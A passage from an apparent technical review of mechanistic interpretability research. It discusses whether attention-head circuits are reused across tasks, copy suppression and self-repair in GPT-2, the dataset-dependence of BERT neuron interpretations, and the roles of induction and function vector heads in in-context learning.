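Even so, the experiment shows only what the S-inhibition heads can do with colors. In the unmodified model they slightly hurt performance, since patching them improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. So the detection of repeats and the final copying step transfer without intervention, while the inhibition step transfers only if a researcher supplies its input. The content gatherers sit in about the same layers as the S-inhibition heads, so Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about which object the question concerns arrives too late for the S-inhibition heads to use.

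### Tasks with less in common

When Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects, they were already studying it and had noticed that it seemed to call for the same strategy as the name task. The 78% overlap is therefore probably near the high end of what two tasks share.

For contrast, they analyzed two more tasks in GPT-2 Medium. One was choosing an end year later than a given start year, a task whose GPT-2 circuit Shi and colleagues also tested. Of the 18 components in its circuit, only three also appear in the indirect object circuit and four in the Colored Objects circuit. Most of these shared components are induction heads, which respond to repeated patterns in any text.

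This contrast is less sharp than it seems, because half of the 18 components are MLP blocks and the comparison between names and colors counted only heads. The later-year circuit shares three of its nine heads with one task and four with the other, while the Colored Objects circuit shares 25 of its 28 heads with the indirect object circuit.

The other task was naming a country's capital. Four of the 16 components in its circuit are also in both the name and color circuits. These four are all mover heads, and they make up more than half of the circuit's seven heads. On this task they attend to the country and raise the logit for its capital, a word that doesn't occur in the prompt. Some of the heads in the 78% overlap therefore do more than copy a word from a list.

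Overlap in heads also shrinks as models grow. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output for names and for colors. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the ten name heads in GPT-2 XL behaved as movers or negative movers on both tasks, so the model may use the same method for both even when the most important heads differ.

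### Continuing sequences

A shared circuit should be easier to find when the tasks are more similar. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) compares three tasks in GPT-2 small that all amount to counting. In the first, the prompt contains sentences in which people are born in February, March and April, and the correct next word is May. The other two use numerals (2, 3, 4) or number words (two, three, four) in place of the months. To find each circuit, Lan and colleagues removed components one at a time, as long as the remaining components kept 80% of the model's logit difference.

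Four heads and an MLP block turned out to be important in all three circuits. Three of the heads have roles specific to sequences:

- Head 4.4 attends from one member of a sequence to another, but only if the members are in order.
- Head 7.11 brings information about the recent members to the last position.
- Head 9.1 attends to the latest member and promotes what comes next, such as "79" after "78".

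The MLP block in the tenth layer seems to be mainly responsible for moving to the next member, because the model's internal prediction usually becomes correct only after that block. The fourth head, 0.1, is a duplicate token head from the indirect object circuit, and it probably responds to the template's repeated wording.

For "August", head 9.1 promotes "eighth" and "ninth" rather than "September", which suggests that months and numbers share some representation of order.

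Lan and colleagues then ran each of these circuits, and the indirect object circuit, on all three tasks. They scored each run by the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

| Circuit | On numerals | On number words | On months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Indirect object | −7% | −16% | −9% |

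The number word circuit handles numerals well because it contains all but one of the heads in the numerals circuit, but the numerals circuit does much worse on number words. The months circuit does poorly on both numerals and number words. All three tasks share a core set of components, but each also needs components outside that core.

The last row is a useful control. The indirect object circuit that Lan and colleagues ran kept all 12 of the model's MLP blocks and its usual 26 heads, but it still scored a repeat of the last member above the next member. The MLP blocks alone therefore can't explain why the sequence circuits work on each other's tasks.

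Lan and colleagues also tested transfer more broadly in Llama-2-7B, a larger model from Meta. They ablated the 80 to 90 of its 1,024 attention heads that they had found for each type of sequence, then gave the model two-digit addition and subtraction problems. It got 92% to 100% of the answers wrong, compared with 20% to 33% when they ablated 100 random heads instead. They take this to suggest that counting and arithmetic share circuits.

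Random heads are a weak comparison, though, because a random set will miss many of the heads that every task needs. The sequence heads could therefore be essential to arithmetic without doing anything numerical there. Lan and colleagues also ablated just the three most important heads and asked the model which month it would be after a given number of months. The model then got 37% of its previously correct answers wrong, compared with 13% after ablating three random heads.

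The same doubt applies to a more recent result. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) chose eight heads in Pythia-410M using only prompts made of long runs of the symbols B and C, with varying counts of each. They then gave the model sixteen short reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed, and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The effect therefore carries over from symbols to sentences, but both sets of prompts called for "yes" or "no", so the same result would also appear if the heads only helped to produce those answers.

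### Editing strings

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) had more control over their tasks because they trained their own model. It has about 58 million parameters and performs only ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying or reversing them. They looked for circuits at a finer level than whole heads and MLP blocks, deciding separately whether to keep each number in those components' outputs.

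Most pairs of circuits had an overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for three related operations overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42: reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and shifting its first symbol to the end. These circuits mostly failed on each other's tasks, even though their overlap suggests a shared mechanism. The reversing circuit got 1% of swaps and no shifts right. The swapping circuit got 27% of reversals right, the best of the six transfers. Overlap also predicted little in the middle range of Hanna and colleagues' comparisons.

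Scoring over whole strings can overstate how well a circuit transfers. The copying circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 on the swapping task over whole strings, but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping require different symbols. The whole-string score was higher because the circuit kept copying, and most of a swapped string is the same as the original.

Other combinations worked better. The circuit for writing a string twice got 90% of plain copies right, as one might expect if it contains a copying circuit. Mondorf and colleagues also merged it with the reversing circuit and tested the result on a new task, writing a string with its last symbol doubled. The merged circuit scored 78%, compared with 6% and 0% for the two circuits alone.

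Mondorf and colleagues see this as evidence of some modularity in the network, though they offer only a tentative account of why the merger works. However, accuracy on reversal dropped from 96% for the reversing circuit to 10% for the merged one. If the merged circuit were two working modules side by side, it should have kept the ability to reverse.

### Ablating another task's circuit

By including tasks with little in common, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Li and Subramani (2026), tries to distinguish a shared method from parts that every task needs. There are six tasks:

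- two-digit addition
- evaluating true-or-false expressions
- the indirect object task
- a multiple-choice question about an object's color
- easy science exam questions
- hard science exam questions

The experiments used five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP changes how the gradient is computed to approximate real patching more closely.

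For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani took the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit, S, consists of the components that appear in at least half of these single-prompt circuits. Their measure of *consistency* is the share of a single-prompt circuit C that belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over prompts:

consistency = average of |S ∩ C| / |C|

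If it is high, the model uses largely the same components on every prompt of the task.

The *specificity gap* compares the damage done by different circuits. For a task A, it is

gap(A) = (drop in accuracy on A after ablating A's circuit) − (average drop on A after ablating each other task's circuit)

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 20 points on average, the gap is 40 points. A gap of zero means that ablating a task's own circuit lowers accuracy on that task no more than ablating the other circuits does on average.

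Li and Subramani ran the whole analysis twice, once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

| Units in the circuit | Attribution method | Median consistency | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
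| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are stable across prompts but hardly specific to their task, while those made of neurons are specific but have few neurons that recur across prompts. Ablating with average values instead of zeros gave much the same results. The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points each, and it is close to zero in the other three models.

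The component circuits are not specific to their tasks because they consist largely of the same components. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. In the Gemma models, the circuits for true-or-false expressions and for picking the right name were identical. For comparison, Rai and colleagues found average overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of a single task, although they counted connections instead of components.

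In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern for inactive heads. The other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task. One of them puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in the indirect object task.

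Li and Subramani also separated the components that two circuits shared from those in only one of them. For this test, they used a stricter definition of a circuit that included only components appearing on every prompt. For five of the six tasks, ablating the shared components did the most damage, and ablating the components unique to a task's circuit hurt other tasks about as much as that task, or more. For addition, the unique components accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so the method can find a task-specific circuit when there is one.

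### Neurons and sparse features

The neuron results also have an exception, the indirect object task. Ablating the neuron circuit for this task didn't change the model's accuracy on it. This fits the earlier GPT-2 findings, because a circuit made only of MLP neurons leaves out the attention heads.

Low consistency might partly come from how these circuits are built. In a model with about 240,000 neurons, the top 10% is about 24,000, and many of those probably have tiny effects and move in and out of the list by chance. But consistency stayed far lower for neurons than for components at every circuit size Li and Subramani tried, including the top 1%.

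One might hope that the features found by a sparse autoencoder would be both consistent and specific, since they are meant to correspond to meaningful concepts. A preliminary test in Gemma 2 2B suggests otherwise. These are the averages over the six tasks, with the gap as a percentage of the task's normal accuracy:

| Units, Gemma 2 2B | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91% to 100%, by task | −0.2% |
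| MLP neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Sparse features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The features behaved much like neurons, although the feature circuits were about a tenth of the size, with 226 features on average compared with 2,242 neurons. Most of the gain in consistency came from addition, where consistency rose from 4% to 41%.

On the indirect object task, Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that recurred across prompts, and the model still got every name right. When they instead ablated the top features for each prompt, the right name became far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features which pick out the name change from prompt to prompt. In this case, selecting only the features that prompts share left out the part of the circuit that picks the name.

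### A shared method or parts that every task needs

Li and Subramani challenge all three earlier studies of reuse. Merullo et al., Lan et al. and Mondorf et al. each treated shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm, without ruling out that the components are needed for every task. Fourteen MLP blocks common to addition, science questions and picking names look more like general infrastructure than a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani suggest that such blocks store knowledge or convert tokens into a form that later layers can use. This would also be a problem for anyone trying to edit a model's facts by changing the weights of a single block.

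Another, more favorable interpretation is that models may reuse general operations, such as retrieving something from earlier in the text, because this helps them handle new situations. If so, the shared parts would deserve study for their own sake.

The near-zero gaps may partly reflect the size of the circuits. The EAP-IG circuits contain most of the MLP blocks in each model. In Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit for a single prompt has 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and in Llama-3.2-3B the addition circuit has all 28. Ablating that much of a model would damage almost any task, and if every ablation brings accuracy down to near zero, the gap will be near zero too, however much the circuits differ. The neuron circuits are much smaller, at around 1% of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B, so part of the difference between the component and neuron results may come from how much of the model was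 removed. The neuron gap shrinks from 29.4 to 18.1 points when the single-prompt circuits grow from the top 10% to the top 30%. The stricter test partly addresses this concern, because it used circuits about a third of the size and also found little specificity outside addition.

The circuit found for a task also depends on the attribution method. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Some of the similarity across tasks may therefore come from EAP-IG itself, especially its tendency to give MLP blocks high scores.

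Two tasks can evidently depend on the same MLP block but use mostly different parts of it, which is neither a shared algorithm nor infrastructure in the usual sense. In Gemma 2 2B, each block has more than 9,000 neurons, and the neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions. Ablating one task's neurons hurt the other tasks far less than it hurt that task. If the shared blocks did exactly the same thing for every task, it should have hurt them all about as much.

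MLP blocks make up the great majority of what Li and Subramani's tasks have in common, so the finding that everything overlaps rests mainly on components that Merullo and colleagues left out of their 78% overlap figure. In Li and Subramani's study, the newer of the two, attention heads appear mostly in the parts of a circuit that another task does not share.

Merullo and colleagues' contrast tasks provide a rough baseline for the 78% overlap. Unrelated tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared between a third and just over half of their heads with the name or color circuits, compared with 25 of 28 for Colored Objects. So the two tasks have more in common than unrelated tasks do, but the difference is smaller than the 78% alone suggests.

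The challenge largely doesn't apply to the repair experiment. A specificity gap measures how much accuracy depends on a set of components, not how those components affect each other. Merullo and colleagues predicted that redirecting three heads would change where certain later heads attend, and it did. Finding that interaction in dozens of other tasks would fit their conclusion well, since they describe it as a general mechanism for choosing among alternatives in the text. The experiment can't show how often the model uses this mechanism without intervention, and on Colored Objects the model mostly doesn't use it.

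Other work on attention heads also suggests that reuse depends on the type of task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that, on average, 73% of the heads associated with a task stayed the same when the style of the prompt changed. Similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of facts, shared many of these heads, while unrelated ones such as translation often used a different set. However, a head shared by several tasks often produced a different output for each.

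## Single components whose role was tested on ordinary text

Comparing tasks in pairs covers only the tasks someone thought to compare. Researchers have tested one attention head in GPT-2 small much more broadly, on ordinary text.

### A head that works against the right answer

Head 10.7, often written L10H7, is one of the two negative name movers in the indirect object circuit. It lowers the logit for the correct name ("Mary" in the usual example). Judging by that task alone, the head makes the model worse, so it's hard to see why training would produce it.

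In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the head on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. They found that its main role is *copy suppression*, which means that when the model is about to repeat a word from earlier in the text, the head makes that word less likely. Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war" rather than a second "love".

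1. **Prior copying.** Components in earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the text.
2. **Attention.** At "and", head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. **Suppression.** The head lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

On the indirect object task, the same steps happen to lower the logit of the correct answer, "Mary". The name movers predict "Mary", so the head attends to that name and suppresses it, though not by enough to change the model's answer. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to the head with values from prompts where no name repeats, the head attended about equally to both names. The head therefore attends to whichever name the name movers predict.

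### Evidence from text and from weights

McDougall and colleagues first looked at the 5% of completions where removing the head did the most damage, which account for half of its benefit to the model. They counted a completion as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- Just before the head, the model's ten likeliest predictions included a word from the text. (They read off these predictions with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step to the residual stream partway through.)
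- That word was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Of the completions they sampled, 80% met all three conditions. For example, in "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", the head makes the model less likely to predict another "Adobe" where the next word should be "passwords".

The next two tests used only the head's weights. One set of weights determines where a head attends, and another determines what it adds to the residual stream from there. McDougall and colleagues tested each set across GPT-2 small's whole vocabulary.

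An analysis of the head's output weights found that, for 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token put that token's logit among the ten that fell most. The pattern also held in real text, where the figure was 78.2% for tokens that received more than a tenth of the head's attention.

The researchers used the attention weights to test which earlier token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was an earlier copy of the predicted token. The match was weaker when the head received the vector for a token in the text instead of one for a predicted token. This suggests that the head does more than match similar vectors, which might also have produced the first result because GPT-2 small uses one matrix both to read tokens in and to score its predictions.

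The last test measured how much of the head's behavior these two properties explain. McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression:

- They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages.
- From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit.

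They then calculated

effect explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head ablated)

where D is the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. If keeping only copy suppression left the predictions unchanged, the score would be 1. It was 0.769, so this one mechanism preserves 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output. For the 1% of completions where the head matters most, it preserves 88.1%.

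### What the remaining share leaves open

Some of the other 23% is probably copy suppression that the test defines too narrowly to count, so the remainder need not mean that the head has a second function. In 42% of the cases McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't first, and in 90% of those cases the token that came first was closely related to it. After "prisons", for example, the head mostly suppresses "prison". The test keeps only the effect on the exact token, so it discards the suppression of related tokens. Function words such as "of" and "their" are real exceptions, because the head hardly suppresses them.

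The 76.9% also depends on how the effect is measured. When McDougall and colleagues used the size of the change in the model's loss on each completion, copy suppression explained only 45%. Variants of the same test preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in late layers, so those heads are a better baseline than zero. Head 10.7 scored higher than all of them, but by less than 76.9% alone suggests.

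The account is weakest on what triggers the head. McDougall and colleagues recalculated its attention using only the signal for the predicted token, which preserved 25% of the effect. Adding related words and fitting a correction for every token in the vocabulary raised that to 61%. The head's attention therefore also depends on something they could not identify. In most of the worst failures, the head was attending to a capitalized word, so they thought the test was missing cases of copy suppression rather than revealing another task. They don't claim to explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

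Even with these gaps, the evidence for a general role is much better than any single task could provide. The text all came from one collection, but the weight tests don't depend on any text. The head also suppressed the continuation of repeated patterns in sequences of random tokens more than any other head in the model did.

It is less clear why training produces such a head. The head lowers the model's average loss, but it hurts almost as many completions as it helps. Removing its direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head may have formed to limit crude copying by earlier heads.

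The order of events in another model family fits that idea. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that Pythia models prefer the repeated name on the indirect object task early in training. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 32% of the time, partly because some heads were copying the repeated name. A head that suppresses this name developed later. Putting that head's final weights into the early model recovered 35% to 68% of the eventual improvement, depending on model size. However, this head suppresses the wrong name, while head 10.7 suppresses the right one, so the result is only weak evidence about how head 10.7 formed.

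### Self-repair

Backup heads are one case of *self-repair*, in which later components make up for part of what an ablation removes. Copy suppression is another, because the negative heads have nothing to suppress if the ablation leaves no component predicting "Mary".

McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total change. Backup heads accounted for much of the rest, through the opposite mechanism. The name movers' output normally makes backup heads attend less to the predicted name, so without it the backup heads attend more to that name and copy it.

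Like backup heads, negative heads distort the results of ablation. Suppose that the name movers add 3 to the logit for "Mary" and a negative head subtracts 1. Removing the name movers also stops the suppression, so the logit falls by only 2, and the name movers seem a third less important than they are. A search for components that help with the task will also leave out the negative head, because removing it improves the score.

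These "repair" heads may be doing what they always do rather than reacting to damage. An ordinary ablation can't settle this, because it compares only two states, with and without the component. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore changed the output of two name movers in steps, from its normal value to the value it has when the two names are swapped. They then measured the contributions of ten later heads in the circuit.

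Seven of the ten heads responded linearly, and all seven supported the right answer more as the name movers' signal weakened. Wang and colleagues had labeled five of those seven as backups. Head 10.7 had the steepest response, seven times that of the next head. This suggests that the backups already respond to the name movers in the intact model, rather than only after a failure. A straight line predicted the intermediate steps well, but other smooth curves might have done so too, and the test covers only ten heads on one task.

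Ahmad and colleagues also found that ablation removes different amounts on different prompts. When they replaced a name mover head with its average output, its signal left the normal range on 40% of prompt pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9. Two heads can therefore get different scores partly because the same method disturbs one of them more.

The error from self-repair can be large and varies with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the weight tests from *Copy Suppression* to find suppressing heads in six Pythia models. They then ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and compared the models at the point where this had removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution.

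| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop in the final logit difference | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| Suppression before the ablation | 1.1 | 0.2 |

In the smaller model, the final answer improved very slightly, so a researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the ablated heads do nothing. In the larger model, about three-quarters of the loss remained. Much of the difference arises because the smaller model had far more suppression to release. Gupta and colleagues measured all of this on indirect object prompts, so they did not test whether the Pythia heads suppress copying on ordinary text.

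One remedy is to ablate the known components first and then look for others whose contribution grows. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies this method to eight models outside the GPT-2 family. Adding the heads this method selected worked better than adding the same number of random heads in all eight models, and better than adding the next heads of the same type in five.

### Neurons whose meaning depends on the dataset

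Copy suppression is a case where a narrow task gave a misleading picture and ordinary text corrected it. But ordinary text can mislead as well, if it all comes from one place. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a Google model that turns whole sentences into vectors. The final vector for a sentence contains 768 numbers, and Bolukbasi and colleagues call each of them a neuron. (These are not the neurons inside MLP blocks.)

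A common way to interpret a neuron is to find the sentences that activate it most and look for what they share. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Neuron 221 looked meaningful in each of the three they describe, but its meaning changed:

| Dataset | Sentences that most activated neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
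| Wikipedia passages for question answering | Historical events, starting with a date |
| Novels | Characters taking out an object, such as a business card |

Anyone who had used only the Quora questions could have called it a song neuron.

To see how common this is, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were strongly activating or random. They studied 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions, each of which combines all 768 numbers.

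| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Most activating for a neuron | 80% |
| Most activating for a random direction | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 14% |

Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets. The result for random directions is more worrying, because they looked just as meaningful as neurons even though there is no reason to expect them to stand for anything.

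Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbors and share a topic. The four datasets also occupy different regions, so each has different sentences at its far edge. The annotators' imagination probably contributed too, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

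BERT may still have general directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within any one dataset. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce. The most activating sentences are a bad way to find these directions because they show only the extreme examples from one dataset.

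The study of head 10.7 avoided most of this problem. McDougall and colleagues began with the completions where the head mattered most, and the 80% figure describes only those. But their ablation covered the full range of the head's activity, and they tested the head's effect on the output as well as what activates it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) similarly argues that neurons that promote one particular next word should affect the output more consistently. The prompts that most activated these neurons also came from at least two text collections. Both points are reasons to expect less of an illusion, though the argument still relies on the most activating prompts.

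*Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) describes a head that attended only to the word "Phishing" on one text classification dataset but had no clear attention pattern on the others. Two other heads were useful on every dataset, and disabling them lowered average accuracy from 70.7% to 66.8%.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examines small groups of neurons that supposedly signal when a model is making things up. A classifier reading such neurons detected hallucinations across the models and datasets tested. But the choice of neurons was not unique, so successful detection doesn't show that those particular neurons are responsible for hallucinations.

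### Letter-selecting heads in Chinchilla

The third case concerns a much larger model and a description that was partly right. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. They examined how it gets from the answer's text to the right letter, rather than how it knows the answer. This step is a separate skill, since the 7-billion-parameter version scored 32% when it could choose the text of an answer but 26%, about chance, when it had to give the letter.

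Lieberum and colleagues used questions from six MMLU topics to find 32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks that together account for 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. Patching all 45 components from one question into another made the model give the first question's answer letter most of the time. Some of the heads, called *correct letter heads*, attend from the end of the prompt to the right label, say "C", and raise its logit. They depend on earlier heads that gather the content of the right answer, much like the content gatherers in the Colored Objects circuit.

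Where a head attends depends on how well a *query* from the current position matches a *key* from each earlier one. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions without losing performance on the benchmark. They guessed that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list, so a query for "the third item" would match the key at "C".

If so, the labels themselves shouldn't matter. Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts in several ways and tested whether patching the compressed attention still moved the answer:

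- **New formatting.** Replacing the line breaks between answers, or removing the introductory sentence, made no significant difference.
- **Random letters.** With labels such as O, E, B and P, the patch recovered only a third to a half of the loss, which here measures how little probability the model gives the right label.
- **Numbers.** With labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly, and the correct letter heads seemed not to contribute at all. In informal checks, they paid almost no attention to the numbers.

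The internal vectors show the same gradient. In the head that Lieberum and colleagues examined most closely, the queries and keys for random letters pointed in roughly the same direction as those for A to D but were shorter, and those for numbers were shorter still. They conclude that the three dimensions partly encode position in a list and partly encode the specific letters A, B, C and D.

The random-letter result is clearer evidence against the three-dimensional description than against the heads' role. Lieberum and colleagues derived the three dimensions from prompts labeled A to D, so the heads may use other dimensions for other letters. The number result is stronger evidence against the heads' role, but it is hard to interpret because the model performed poorly.

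These heads have been tested much more narrowly than head 10.7. The same results appeared on a synthetic multiple-choice dataset that required no factual knowledge, but Lieberum and colleagues state that they have no evidence about what the heads do on text in general, where lists with lettered answers are rare. The heads might have a broader role that explains their behavior on these questions, as copy suppression explained the behavior of the negative name movers, or they might have several unrelated roles.

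### How typical head 10.7 is

Head 10.7 may be unusually easy to describe. McDougall and colleagues ran their attention-weight test on every head in GPT-2 Medium, and the two heads that stood out most were among the three that most reduce the correct name's score in that model. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism in either GPT-2 Medium or Pythia.

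Surveys of newer models have looked at many heads in less depth. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) scored 192 heads from six layers of Gemma 4 31B on 95 varied English sentences. Only 38 counted as having a single function, such as attending to the previous token. That count is generous, because a head qualified by scoring 1.5 times the average on one pattern and could still follow other patterns.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorts the attention of 1,024 heads into types of operation and finds that almost every head mixes several. The most common operation accounts for less than a quarter of the median head's attention, excluding attention to the tokens that heads attend to by default.

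Both surveys measure only where heads attend, but the description of head 10.7 also covers what the head does to the output. A word that the model is about to repeat can be anywhere in the text, so a copy suppression head could look like a mixture by its attention alone and still do the same thing with every word it attends to. To check for this, researchers would also have to test each head's effect on the output.

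## Induction heads, retrieval heads and in-context learning

The copy suppression claim concerns one head. Researchers have made the much broader claim that *induction heads*, which help detect repeated names in the indirect object circuit, produce most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. That ability ranges from reusing a name to learning a new task from a few examples, but researchers identify the heads with a test that involves only repeating nonsense text.

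### How an induction head works

When a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head attends to B and makes B a likelier next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate this with the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Dursleys" takes up three tokens, "D", "urs" and "leys". Predicting the last of these takes two heads:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous token head adds to each position a record of the token before it. The first "leys" now carries the mark "after 'urs'".
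2. At the next "urs", the induction head attends to the position with that mark and raises the logit for "leys".

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, but it can also mislead models. The passage mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter", and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there after their induction heads formed.

Researchers find induction heads by giving the model a string of random tokens twice in a row. Grammar and memorized phrases are no help, so the model can predict the second copy only by repeating the first. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used strings of 50 tokens. For each token in the second copy, they measured how strongly a head attends to the token that followed it in the first copy. Olsson and colleagues also require that the head raise the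 logit of the token it attends to.

### The claim about in-context learning

In-context learning means making better predictions because of what the prompt contains, with no change to the model's weights. Researchers measure it in two ways:

- **Token-loss difference.** On ordinary text, a model's loss (its prediction error) falls as the context gets longer, so researchers take the loss on the 50th token and subtract the loss on the 500th.
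- **Few-shot accuracy.** The prompt contains several solved examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", and researchers count how often the model answers correctly.

Olsson and colleagues used the first measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. They studied 34 transformers and argued that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in models of any size. Three of their arguments matter most here:

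- **Timing.** Induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss), where it stayed.
- **Architecture.** One-layer models can't form induction heads, which need a head in an earlier layer, and these models never made the jump. They did make it after Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer was enough.
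- **Ablation.** In small models without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference.

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and rated the evidence there as correlational. They also suggested that the timing could instead reflect a point in training when the model learns to combine layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time.

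Literal copying can't solve the antonym example above, because the answer, "dirty", is nowhere in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed that the same heads also match more loosely, so that the new pair only has to resemble the earlier one. They observed some heads behaving this way, which made a broader role plausible. But their ablations measured token-loss difference and did not test how much few-shot accuracy depends on these heads.

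### Function vector heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, proposed a different mechanism, in which certain heads carry a summary of the task itself. Yin and Steinhardt identify these *function vector (FV) heads* as follows:

1. Average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate one task, such as giving antonyms.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate anything.
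3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

The FV heads are those with the largest average rise across tasks. The sum of their average outputs for one task is a *function vector*. When researchers insert the antonym vector into a prompt with no antonym examples, the model can start giving antonyms. Todd and colleagues concluded that the vector works as a reference to a function and doesn't just make likely answer words more probable.

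### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks using prompts with ten solved examples. They identified the FV heads using a separate set of 26 tasks.

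Induction heads and function vector (FV) heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of FV heads did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores are related, since in most models the top FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

This correlation can distort ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top heads of each kind, removing FV heads reduced performance the most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads. The induction heads might have mattered only because some of them were also FV heads. So they repeated the experiment, keeping any head in the top 2% by FV score when they ablated induction heads, and any head in the top 2% by induction score when they ablated FV heads.

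With this rule, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the effects of removing FV heads and induction heads widened with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

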